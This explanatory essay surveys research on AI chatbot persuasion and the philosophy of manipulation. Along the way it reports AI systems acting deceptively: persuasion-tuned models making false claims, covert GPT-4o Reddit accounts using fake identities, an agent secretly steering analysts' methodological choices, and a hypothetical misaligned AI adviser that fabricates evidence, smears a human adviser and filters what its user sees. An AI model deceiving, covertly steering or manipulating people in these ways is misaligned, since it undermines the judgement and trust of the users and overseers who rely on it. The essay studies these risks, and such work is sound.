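Many of the facts that models used to persuade people were wrong, which makes their reliance on facts less encouraging for rational persuasion. In the 19-model study, an AI fact-checker scored the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Its scores closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. The average was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, which Hackenburg and colleagues counted as accurate.

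The changes that made models more persuasive generally made them less accurate. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information lowered the share of its claims that were accurate to 62%, from 78% under other instructions. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The March 2025 GPT-4o was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate than its less persuasive predecessor, and the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

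Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would produce a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. Conversations with this combination contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate (about 7), compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate (about 1), in the average conversation in the study.

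The evidence suggests that false claims were a by-product of the models making more claims, and did not themselves make the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues took the total number of claims into account, making more false ones did not increase persuasion. Training models to imitate earlier conversations made them 4.9 points more accurate without making them less persuasive. Telling one model to make information up did not make it more persuasive, but this test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points.

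If this is right, persuasion doesn't require false claims, but a model pushed to produce more facts may run out of good ones and start making some up. Someone who asks a chatbot for a strong, well-evidenced case about AI risk could therefore get a less accurate one, even without asking it to lie.

The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy did not appear everywhere. In Lin and colleagues' Canadian experiment, chatbots that could use facts were 4.7 points more accurate on a 100-point scale than those that couldn't. In Poland there was no clear difference.

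Chatbots arguing for the more right-wing candidate were also less accurate. In the United States, those arguing for Trump scored 22.5 points lower than those arguing for Kamala Harris. The gap was 6.3 points in Poland and 4.7 in Canada. The same pattern appeared when Lin and colleagues had 12 other models write opening messages for the American experiment. According to Nature Asia (2025), the political scientists Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai attributed the inaccuracies to imbalances in what the models "know", and noted that the models had explicit instructions to be truthful.

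An AI fact-checker might be biased, so Lin and colleagues asked 801 Democrats and Republicans to judge its assessments of 80 statements. On average, this politically balanced group agreed with every assessment. But the fact-checker sometimes marked down opinions as well as errors. For example, it gave zero to a passage praising Trump's integrity and to another praising Harris's, so the American gap doesn't measure only false statements.

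Chatbots were equally persuasive to voters whether or not they told the truth, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

### Changing minds and getting signatures

All these results concern what people say they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same methods make people act. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate page. The models had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade.

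The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second. The second figure comes from only eight strategies, so few that the experiment could miss even a fairly strong relation.

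In both experiments, the chatbots that people said taught them the most also tended to change their attitudes the most (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85). Learning had no such relation to signing (−0.15 and −0.16). In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue changed attitudes more than any other strategy but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points over the control group. Letting the model combine every method increased signing the most, by 23.7 points. Helping people plan when and how to act added 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments added 20.6.

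Hackenburg and colleagues think that changing minds and getting people to act are separate tasks. Attitudes shifted mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. Someone who already agrees may need a reason to act today rather than another fact about nuclear weapons.

This could be a problem for AI risk communication, because so many people are already worried. A campaign that wants them to contact a politician may gain little from explaining the danger again, so it may be tempted to use the other strategies in the experiment. Some are harmless, such as helping a willing person choose a time to act, which doesn't bypass their reasoning. Others, such as making people imagine how much they would regret doing nothing, are closer to pressure. The temptation shouldn't be overstated, though, because the best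 strategy beat the worst by only 7.5 points, and even plain information won many signatures.

### Why would more claims persuade?

A model's arguments may be persuasive because each claim adds evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that a proposed AI law would prevent accidents. They then hear ten independent facts, each 1.1 times as likely to be true if the law would work as if it wouldn't. Raising their confidence to 63% would be good reasoning.

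The calculation fails if the persuader picked the facts because they all support one side. Ten favourable facts are much weaker evidence when a chatbot could have found ten for any position, and a careful listener would allow for that. A chatbot defending one position also leaves the listener uninformed about the others. Lisa Argyle writes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the 19-model study and the election experiments, that the ideal in which people yield to the better argument works only if they can consider reliable information about many positions.

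A longer list might also be more likely to include a claim that suits the listener. If each claim has a 3% chance of suiting a given listener, a list of 10 will include a suitable claim for 26% of listeners, and a list of 37 will include one for 68%. Whether the listener is reasoning depends on why the claim suits them. A commuter who learns that free buses would serve their route has found a relevant reason, unlike someone who responds to a claim because it flatters a prejudice. The small effect of personal data is some evidence against the idea that longer lists persuade by including a suitable claim, because a model that knew a person's politics and reasons should have found such a claim more often.

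Finally, the number of claims might itself make a case look strong. The elaboration likelihood model, a long-standing theory in psychology, distinguishes thinking arguments through from relying on shortcuts, such as assuming that anyone with so many facts must be right. This shortcut makes some sense with humans, who have to work to gather facts. But a language model can produce many claims in seconds, whether or not they are true, so their number is weak evidence that the case is strong. A listener who is persuaded by the number of claims has not examined the reasons, so the persuasion is not rational even if every claim is true.

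In the contest with expert humans, claim density also predicted which human persuaders did better, so the effect can't depend entirely on people trusting machines to be objective. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words, so listeners were not just responding to length. Neither result shows whether listeners were weighing the claims or were merely impressed by their number.

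False claims seem to persuade people as well as true ones do, but this doesn't settle whether people are persuaded through reasoning. Someone who reasons carefully from a false statement they can't check is still reasoning, although they may reach the wrong conclusion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* offers a hint in favour of reasoning, since telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. Careful listeners would discount one-sided evidence in this way, but people who simply dislike being pushed would also resist.

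A better test would give some listeners ten strong claims and others the same ten plus twenty that are true but trivial. The extra claims should hardly affect listeners who weigh the evidence, but should be much more persuasive to those who respond to the number of claims. None of these experiments made that comparison.

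## Do the effects reach voters and decision makers outside the laboratory?

In nearly all experiments so far, researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot about a subject the researchers had chosen. Outside the laboratory, people can ignore the chatbot or use it for something else. Recent evidence suggests that a chatbot has little influence over members of the public who haven't asked for its arguments. It may have much more influence over people who rely on AI for their work.

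### Eight weeks of covert argument

The most direct test is Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, which randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

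Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If people rated a policy from 0 to 100 and the standard deviation was 30 points, these shifts would be about 1 point and 11 points.

Kalla also converts the results into answers to a two-option question, on which the covert chatbot persuaded 1 percentage point of people to change sides and the open conversation persuaded 21. A modest average shift can change many people's answers if many of them start close to the dividing line.

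The covert effect may be zero. If the groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 1,050 people, and chance alone would often produce a gap of 0.03 or 0.04 standard deviations between two groups that size. Adjusting for people's earlier views would make the estimate more precise, but 0.034 would still be a very small effect.

### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Kalla concludes that they probably do, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This argument is convincing if the danger is that someone secretly adds a political opinion to a general-purpose chatbot, because a person who uses a chatbot for eight weeks to write emails and plan meals may hardly mention economic policy.

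However, the covert and open conversations differed in more than secrecy, because everyone in the open group had to discuss the policy. If only one user in ten ever raised the topic with the covert chatbot, and the 0.034 is an average over all users, then those who did raise it would have moved by 0.34, about as much as people in the open conversation. Covert argument would then work well on those who hear it, and a chatbot that brought up the policy itself could be far more persuasive. But if most users discussed the policy every week, the same 0.034 would mean that covert argument hardly works at all.

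The open conversation in the field experiment had a large effect, so the experiment also doesn't suggest that survey experiments are wrong about what happens once a conversation begins. But it would be a mistake to assume that a whole electorate will have such conversations.

Between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on how pollsters ask, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Princeton-based CITP Blog. In the last days before the November midterms, the blog's researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask the same election questions both with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations on and with it off. With memory on, the answers leaned about a tenth of a point further towards the user's own party on a seven-point scale. ChatGPT recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting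 advice.

These results are preliminary, but they suggest that ChatGPT is ordinarily biased in the opposite direction to Kalla's chatbot. An answer that leans towards what someone already thinks won't change their mind, but it might make them more certain. A real effect of 1 point could still decide a close election if a popular chatbot pushed everyone towards the same side.

### The price of a persuaded voter

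A message can persuade someone only if it reaches them and they accept it. Most experiments measure only acceptance. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of both steps. In their first survey experiment, a chatbot and a video each raised support for a policy on college tuition by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points of that increase remained a month later, so a campaign would need about 20 conversations to gain one lasting supporter.

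They then looked for people willing to talk by advertising on Meta's platforms, first without payment and then offering $1 per conversation. They also worked out the cost of recruiting through Prolific, a website for paid surveys. The table compares these methods with YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
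| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | $3.68 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta users paid $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific users | $2.39 | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | $100 |

Simon, a researcher at Oxford, cites this estimate in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) as a sign that persuasion has become very cheap, at least in theory. But the chatbots' advantage comes from Chen and colleagues' assumptions that chatbots would be just as persuasive in the real world as in the survey, while advertisements would keep only 1% of their effect. They had asked 12 experts for the advertisement figure, and 1% was the lowest answer. The middle answer was 14%, which would lower the cost of advertisements to about $7 per persuaded voter. If chatbots also kept only 14% of their effect, they would cost about $340 to $530 per persuaded voter.

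Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions favour chatbots. They wanted to estimate the most that chatbots could plausibly achieve, and even then the chatbots could not reach many people. Prolific has about 110,000 active American users, who would yield about 5,500 new supporters. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement offering payment, but only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million adults, about half of all adults in the country, would produce about 57,000 supporters.

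These estimates are from May 2025, and newer models are more persuasive. But better arguments don't reach the more than 99% of people who saw the advertisement and never had a proper conversation. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, and thinks getting someone's attention is harder and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

People who notice a chatbot may object to it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that in most research, people have to hear the AI's message, and whether they see such outreach as legitimate isn't considered. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, disclosing the chatbot's purpose, including its exact instructions, reduced persuasion on all 60 policies, by an estimated 2 points or more on each.

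In most experiments, nobody argues for the other side before participants give their final rating. In an election, opponents can reply and both sides can use the same models, while voters hear from friends, newspapers and rival campaigns for months.

### The dog that did not bark in November

American campaigns had a chance to use AI persuasion on a large scale in the 2026 midterms. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs that AI persuasion had worked and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that but lost heavily, and polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

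A few campaigns also used chatbots to text with voters. One reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. If the chatbot raised support by 10 points among everyone who replied, average support among all the targeted voters would rise by only 0.17 points.

The texting figures are better evidence than the election result. The AI-generated advertisements did not converse with voters, so their failure is weak evidence about chatbots, and Republicans might have lost by more without them. A four-point polling error would also hide any one-point shift that AI persuasion caused.

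Foreign propaganda is Tadepalli's other main example. OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used ChatGPT covered five, and none reached a real audience. Many such operations had ChatGPT reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This is good evidence that AI doesn't automatically make propaganda effective. But the models behind the early operations were much weaker than today's, and successful covert operations are the ones investigators are least likely to find.

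Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments make persuasion unusually easy, because participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and treat the chatbot as a trusted source by default. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, reaches a similar conclusion with less confidence. Linch counts attracting attention and building relationships as part of persuasion, and on that broad definition Linch's best guess is that current AI systems fall between an average person and an average professional in persuasiveness. Linch gives the apparent lack of real-world effects more weight than the experiments.

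One of Linch's examples, however, suggests that AI can persuade people outside the laboratory. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Compared with real users, the accounts were in the 98th percentile for changing minds. In an OpenAI test, contractors had rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile, though rating an argument is different from being persuaded by it. The accounts also used false identities, and one claimed to be a rape victim. The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash.

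The Reddit experiment shows that AI persuasion can work on people who have not signed up for a study. This is consistent with the argument about attention, since people post on that forum to have a debate. The experiment also shows that tests bound by ethical rules can miss some of what an unscrupulous persuader would do.

### Analysts with a biased assistant

None of these experiments tried to persuade legislators, senior officials or company executives. So they don't show whether a chatbot could change the mind of a minister, who has a party and a reputation to protect, and staff who can check its claims.

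*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a trial closer to conditions outside the laboratory. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, to study data and make a policy recommendation. In doing so, they made four choices about method on which experts could reasonably disagree. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin toss decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts did not know about the coin tosses.

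The analysts followed the agent on 86% of the choices about method, where 50% would have meant no influence. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report on the trial, gives more detail. The data concerned a fictional advice programme for farms, and one of the choices was how to measure productivity. Analysts who had already stated a preference switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option, but only 6% of the time when it agreed with them.

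The agent was less persuasive when it argued about the final recommendation. According to Mediafax, 54% of analysts supported extending the programme to every farm when the agent favoured that, compared with 36% when it didn't, a gap that may be due to chance. But the options the agent had favoured in the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the analysts' decisions to expand or end the programme, while always guessing the more common decision would have been right 61% of the time. The agent seems to have influenced the conclusion mainly by influencing the analysis behind it.

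When the analysts justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's points, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half thought the recommendation was more their own than the agent's.

The trial probably exaggerates how easily an expert would give way on something important. Both options were defensible, and the farms were fictional, so nobody's career or party was at stake. Herdagdelen and colleagues also can't say whether the agent convinced the analysts or they just went along with it, though the difference may not matter to a minister who receives the recommendation.

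### The trusted adviser

An AI adviser might gain influence over a politician without being especially eloquent. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical politician who ignores an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, then learns to listen to the AI after the state has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Later, the AI falsely claims that a longtime human adviser is disloyal. A think tank report and a flood of emails from constituents seem to support the claim, but the AI has fabricated or amplified them. When the politician asks for the case against the claim, the AI gives only the weakest arguments.

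The essay argues that the politician would believe the AI because it had so often been right. The lie would look like hundreds of true and useful statements, so the politician would have no reason to check it. The AI would also choose which reports and objections the politician saw. Politicians could protect themselves by checking everything, but that would slow them down, and rivals who trusted their AI systems would get ahead. "Deference" may be a more accurate word for this than "persuasion".

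The argument has limits, some of which the essay acknowledges. It applies to AI systems that are better than people at every job that can be done remotely and that are trying to deceive their users. The claim is also only that such systems could make people believe somewhat outlandish things, not that 1 + 1 = 3.

A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* replied that AI systems would probably be in much the same position as human technical advisers. These advisers are often biased, and may exaggerate threats from their own field, for example, or favour one political side. They have considerable influence, but the commenter wouldn't call them extremely persuasive. The commenter, who had low confidence in this view, thought the essay's story was plausible mainly for AI that was superhuman at persuasion or decision-making.

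The comparison is reassuring as long as politicians can get a second opinion. A finance minister who hears an alarming forecast from a defence expert can ask an economist, who will have different biases. But the economist, the defence expert and the minister's own staff might all use the same AI model. Their advice would then share its bias, and few of them would mention the model if they behaved like the analysts. The essay suggests using competing AI systems to check one another, which would help only if the systems did not share a bias or work together.

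The repeated testing that Finnveden recommends could reveal some biases. But testers have to know which questions to ask, and a slight preference for one reasonable method over another is harder to spot than a false statement.

### A few people or a whole electorate

A campaign to change a whole electorate's views on AI risk would struggle to find enough people willing to talk to a chatbot. At $48 to $74 per person persuaded, changing the minds of 1% of 130 million adults would cost $62 million to $96 million, even if the chatbot worked as well as it did in the survey. Based on the Meta figures, the campaign would run out of willing listeners after persuading about 57,000 people, well short of the 1.3 million it needed. A chatbot would be more useful for answering people who already have questions about AI than for reaching people who don't.

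Reaching a few hundred legislators and their staff is far easier than reaching voters, because a campaign can ask for meetings. Once the campaign has their attention, a well-informed chatbot might persuade them, but AI companies can send lobbyists with their own chatbots.

The analysts' trial suggests that the AI systems officials use to prepare their briefings could matter more than any campaign's chatbot. AI companies control those systems, not campaigners, and some have commercial reasons to play down the risks. If a sympathetic company made its model lean towards caution, officials might adopt stricter policies without noticing why. The campaign would get the policies it wanted without the informed agreement that Critch hoped to win from governments, and officials might drop those policies as soon as they switched to a model that leaned the other way.

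## Where does rational persuasion end and manipulation begin?

A company that quietly tilted officials' briefings towards caution would seem to be manipulating those officials, even if every sentence in the briefings were true, though it is hard to say exactly why. Philosophers agree that manipulation differs from rational persuasion and from coercion, which leaves people no acceptable alternative, but they disagree about what manipulation is. That disagreement affects which AI systems count as manipulative.

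Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) uses an example to show why manipulation is hard to define. A man called Irving wants to change a woman's mind but has run out of good reasons. He could charm her, exaggerate, make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgement. People call all of these manipulation, but it isn't obvious what tactics as different as nagging and exaggerating have in common.

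### Getting around reason

One common view is that manipulation bypasses reason, meaning that it changes what people do without any input from their deliberation. Subliminal advertising, as people popularly imagine it, fits this perfectly. If a message that flashed by too fast to notice could make you buy a cola, you would have had no chance to think about it. (Real subliminal messages have little or no effect, according to a review of studies that *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites.)

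Taken literally, this view counts almost no one as a manipulator. None of Irving's tactics stops the woman from reasoning, since she can still think about what to do while feeling guilty. But a looser definition, covering any influence that isn't a reason, is too broad. Someone who wears a smart suit to a job interview hopes to make an impression that one day's clothes hardly justify, and few people would call that manipulation. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds that people often believe a credible source without thinking the matter through. A doctor who gives an honest diagnosis hasn't manipulated a patient who simply trusts it.

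Some philosophers therefore say that manipulation damages reasoning instead of avoiding it. Joseph Raz wrote that it "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Massimo Renzo, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, argues that manipulators need their target's ability to respond to reasons, because they turn it against the target. This view fits fraud much better, since the victim of a good swindle may reason carefully from what the swindler supplied. But it doesn't settle which reasons people ought to respond to, such as their own goals or the demands of morality, and it is hard to test until someone does.

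### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. In one of its examples, you love martinis but worry about your weight. Your friends post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them, without telling you why, and you decide not to drink that evening. You approve of the decision, and nobody has lied to you. The paper still calls this manipulation because your friends steered your decision without your knowledge. Friends who openly parade martinis in front of you may lead you to a worse decision, but on this account they haven't manipulated you.

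Some AI researchers still use the hidden-influence account. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, describe rational persuasion as openly engaging someone's reasoning and manipulation as covertly exploiting it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) makes the weaker claim that manipulation often operates covertly.

Some guilt trips are completely open. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a holiday in New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous and spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels extremely guilty and cancels. Her father seems to have manipulated her, even though he hid nothing.

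Susser and colleagues reply that making people feel guilty isn't manipulation if they know it is happening. If they can't resist, it is coercion, and if they can resist but don't, bad reasons have persuaded them. This reply is consistent, but it means that open nagging and peer pressure aren't manipulation either, although they are among the most familiar examples of it.

Klenk also thinks the account puts the burden on the wrong people. If exposing an influence stops it from being manipulation, the obvious remedy is to train potential victims to spot it, when it might be better to restrain the manipulators. But Klenk grants that hiddenness solves a problem. If Janice saw what her father was doing, it's unclear what he did wrong if she gave in willingly, or how his conduct differed from coercion if she gave in unwillingly.

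### Faulty beliefs and feelings

In 1996, Noggle proposed that manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the decision. For example, Shakespeare's Iago fills Othello with false beliefs, groundless suspicion and irrational jealousy.

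What counts as manipulation on this account depends on whose ideals are used. Noggle's original version used the manipulator's own, so Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls it influencer-centred. In Barnhill's story, Janice's father thinks she ought to feel extremely guilty. By his standards he is correcting her feelings, so on this version he isn't manipulating her. Other philosophers use objective standards, and would ask how much guilt the trip really deserved.

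Both versions are awkward for AI risk communication. If the speaker's standards count, a campaigner who sincerely believes that extinction is almost certain can't manipulate people by terrifying them about it. If objective standards count, we can't tell whether the campaigner is manipulating anyone until we know how dangerous AI is, which is what people are arguing about.

Nagging is a problem for either version, because a parent who buys a phone after weeks of nagging may have no false beliefs or misplaced feelings. *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle, 2026) discusses a newer theory, in which manipulation works by inducing any kind of mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that giving in to pressure qualifies as a mistake because people do it against their own better judgement. But that may not always be true, since buying the phone might be a sensible way to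 get some peace.

### Pressure

In a 1986 book on medical consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King illustrate manipulation with a doctor who makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that taking it is best, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. On this account, manipulation is pressure short of coercion. It makes refusing unpleasant, but bearable for a reasonable person.

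The pressure account easily explains sulking, nagging and open guilt trips, but not Iago, who deceives Othello without pressing him to do anything. Most philosophers who discuss pressure therefore treat it as only one kind of manipulation, and some define manipulation as either trickery or pressure.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), an early paper on the risks of systems that communicate in language, also draws on several accounts of manipulation. Klenk objects that such combined definitions leave out what different kinds of manipulation have in common. They also make it harder to choose a remedy. For example, a disclaimer can expose a hidden influence, but it won't help someone whom a chatbot is nagging.

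### Indifference to reasons

Klenk proposes instead that manipulators try to influence someone but don't choose their method in order to show them reasons. They needn't want to mislead anybody and will use whatever works, which may sometimes be the truth.

Explaining manipulation as carelessness is most convincing when nobody intended to manipulate. For example, a website owner can have software test several designs and automatically keep the one that sells the most. If that design also makes subscriptions exhausting to cancel, the owner has manipulated customers through carelessness, even without knowing how the design influences them.

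The interview suit is a hard case here too, because the candidate chose it for its effect. The candidate might answer that a suit shows respect for the job, which is a reason of sorts. Judging that answer requires knowing what counts as revealing a reason to someone, and Klenk acknowledges that the account needs more detail on this. He also sees a risk that every generative AI system would count as manipulative, since predicting likely text isn't in itself an attempt to reveal reasons. If the definition covered every chatbot answer, it couldn't be used to tell a good briefing from a bad one.

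### One briefing, four versions

Suppose that a legislator must vote on a bill to require outside safety tests for powerful AI models, and asks a chatbot for a briefing. The campaign group that runs the chatbot wants the bill to pass. The chatbot could write any of these:

- **Balanced:** the best evidence for and against the bill.
- **One-sided:** true evidence for the bill and nothing against it.
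- **Tailored:** true evidence, timed and worded to fit the legislator's anxieties. The chatbot knows that she once ignored a flood warning and has dreaded blame ever since. It sends the briefing late on the night before the vote, and begins with officials who ignored warnings.
- **Invented:** a vivid report of a laboratory accident that never happened.

The table shows whether each account would call the briefing manipulative. It takes "bypassing reason" literally, since the looser versions don't give clear verdicts.

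| Account | Balanced | One-sided | Tailored | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | No | Partly | No |
| Hidden influence | No | If the slant is hidden | If the tailoring is hidden | Yes |
| Faulty mental state | No | If meant to make her too confident | If meant to make her too afraid | Yes |
| Pressure | No | No | If it makes voting no more costly | No |
| Indifference | If balance is only a tactic | If chosen only for effect | If chosen only for effect | Yes |

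Inventing an accident is deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, by a lie or by misleading truths. It is about as clear a case of manipulation as there could be, but the bypassing and pressure accounts don't cover it, because the legislator might reason faultlessly from the fake accident and nobody has pressured her. This is a good reason to think that neither account is complete.

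The one-sided briefing is an example of selective disclosure, which means steering a listener by choosing which true facts to tell. Campaigners often do this openly. A legislator who knows that a leaflet comes from a campaign group can discount it and ask the other side for its own leaflet. If the group calls the same text a neutral briefing, she has no reason to do either. On the hidden-influence account, the text is manipulative only when it is mislabelled in this way. The earlier finding that chatbots become less persuasive when people know their purpose suggests that labelling does affect listeners.

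Even the balanced briefing has to put something first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation described as having a 90% survival rate than one described as having a 10% death rate, though the two are the same. A surgeon has to use one description or the other, but deliberately choosing the more persuasive one can still be manipulative, although some people conclude that it isn't because the choice is unavoidable. Passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that wouldn't excuse a man who deliberately bumped a rival job candidate out of the door.

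The campaign group can defend presenting the evidence in the order that is easiest to understand. But suppose it tests fifty balanced briefings and sends the legislator whichever one wins the most votes for the bill. The indifference account would call that manipulative, even if the briefing left her very well informed. This seems harsh, because the group's indifference may be a fault without harming her in this case.

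The accounts differ most over the tailored briefing. Its timing is the easiest part to condemn, because the late hour is not evidence about the bill and leaves the legislator little time to check anything. The opening is harder to judge. Past failures to heed warnings may be relevant to a vote on safety tests, and the chatbot might have mentioned them to anyone, but it chose them because she feels guilty about the flood. Whether frightening her would be manipulative in itself is a separate question.

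Reading the briefing wouldn't be enough to tell whether it is manipulative. Klenk points out that "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a manipulative guilt trip or an innocent conversation. A test that only counted manipulative cues in the text could give both the same score.

### Good outcomes from bad means

Suppose the invented accident persuades the legislator, the bill passes, and the safety tests later prevent a disaster. That outcome doesn't settle whether the campaign group manipulated her, though the group may feel vindicated. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) explains why by separating process harm, which lies in how someone was persuaded, from outcome harm, which comes from what the person then believes or does.

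Manipulation involves process harm because it damages people's ability to make their own decisions. Rational persuasion doesn't, but it can still lead to harmful outcomes. El-Sayed and colleagues describe someone persuaded by good arguments to feed a child a nutritious meal, without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Similarly, a balanced briefing might lead the legislator to support a bill that turns out badly, even though nobody manipulated her.

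Process harm also explains why a failed attempt at manipulation might matter. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) hold that manipulation always causes process harm, and that attempts can harm people whether or not they work. Susser and colleagues use "manipulation" only for attempts that succeed, and "manipulative practices" for strategies that a reasonable person should expect to succeed. By their definition, a legislator who sees through the fake accident has not been manipulated, though the group's conduct was no better than if the deception had worked.

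The law doesn't always draw the line in the same place. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A lie that led to a good safety law might therefore fall outside the ban.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) ask first whether an influence is manipulation and only then whether it is wrong. Under this approach, a chatbot that secretly steers someone towards something good can still be manipulative. In their experiment, reported in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. The model had a hidden harmful aim for some participants, such as making a lonely person dependent on it, and a hidden benevolent aim for others.

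*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons to object to manipulation even when the result is good. The first, from Kant's ethics, is that manipulation insults people's dignity and takes away their control over their own choices. The second should appeal even to someone who cares only about results. People usually know things about their own situation that outsiders don't, so replacing their judgement with an outsider's tends to produce worse decisions. The legislator may know, for instance, that the bill's wording would let most companies avoid the tests. A persuader who invents an accident to hurry her past her doubts may never hear about the flaw.

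Most philosophers nevertheless think manipulation can sometimes be justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction may see manipulating the legislator to win her vote in much the same way. But the interrogator knows there is a bomb and that the terrorist is withholding its location in order to kill people. The legislator has done nothing wrong, the size of the danger is in dispute, and the campaign group could have sent her the balanced briefing. Even if the stakes justified lying to her, the lie would be manipulation, and the group would still have had a moral reason to look for an honest way to persuade her.

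### Does a machine have to mean it?

Susser and colleagues say that influence is manipulative only if someone intends it to be hidden, and Noggle's original account requires an attempt to produce a faulty state of mind. If chatbots have no intentions, then under these definitions a chatbot can't manipulate anyone by itself. The campaign group might have intended to deceive the legislator, or it might have told the chatbot only to win her support, without imagining that the chatbot would make up an accident.

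Manipulation probably doesn't require a conscious plan, even in people. Marcia Baron argues that it requires only wanting your own way and being reckless about how you get it. Kate Manne's example is Joan, who gives inattentive relatives extravagant presents. The presents make them feel guilty, and although Joan doesn't consciously intend this, her behaviour still seems manipulative. Young children can also be manipulative before they can form complicated intentions.

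Researchers have tried to define manipulation by machines without making claims about machine minds. *Alignment of Language Agents* replaces intent with a test of whether the system's objective gives it an incentive to manipulate, which excludes simple errors. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) keeps the word "intent" but ties it to behaviour. Behaviour would seem to result from planning if the system adapts in ways that maintain or increase its influence on a person. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses a similar idea to distinguish systematic manipulation from chance occurrences.

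On these definitions, whether a fake accident counts as manipulation depends on what led the chatbot to produce it. It is an error if the chatbot occasionally gets facts wrong, whether or not the mistakes help its side, but it is manipulation if training rewarded the chatbot for winning people over and it now makes up accidents more often when they help its side.

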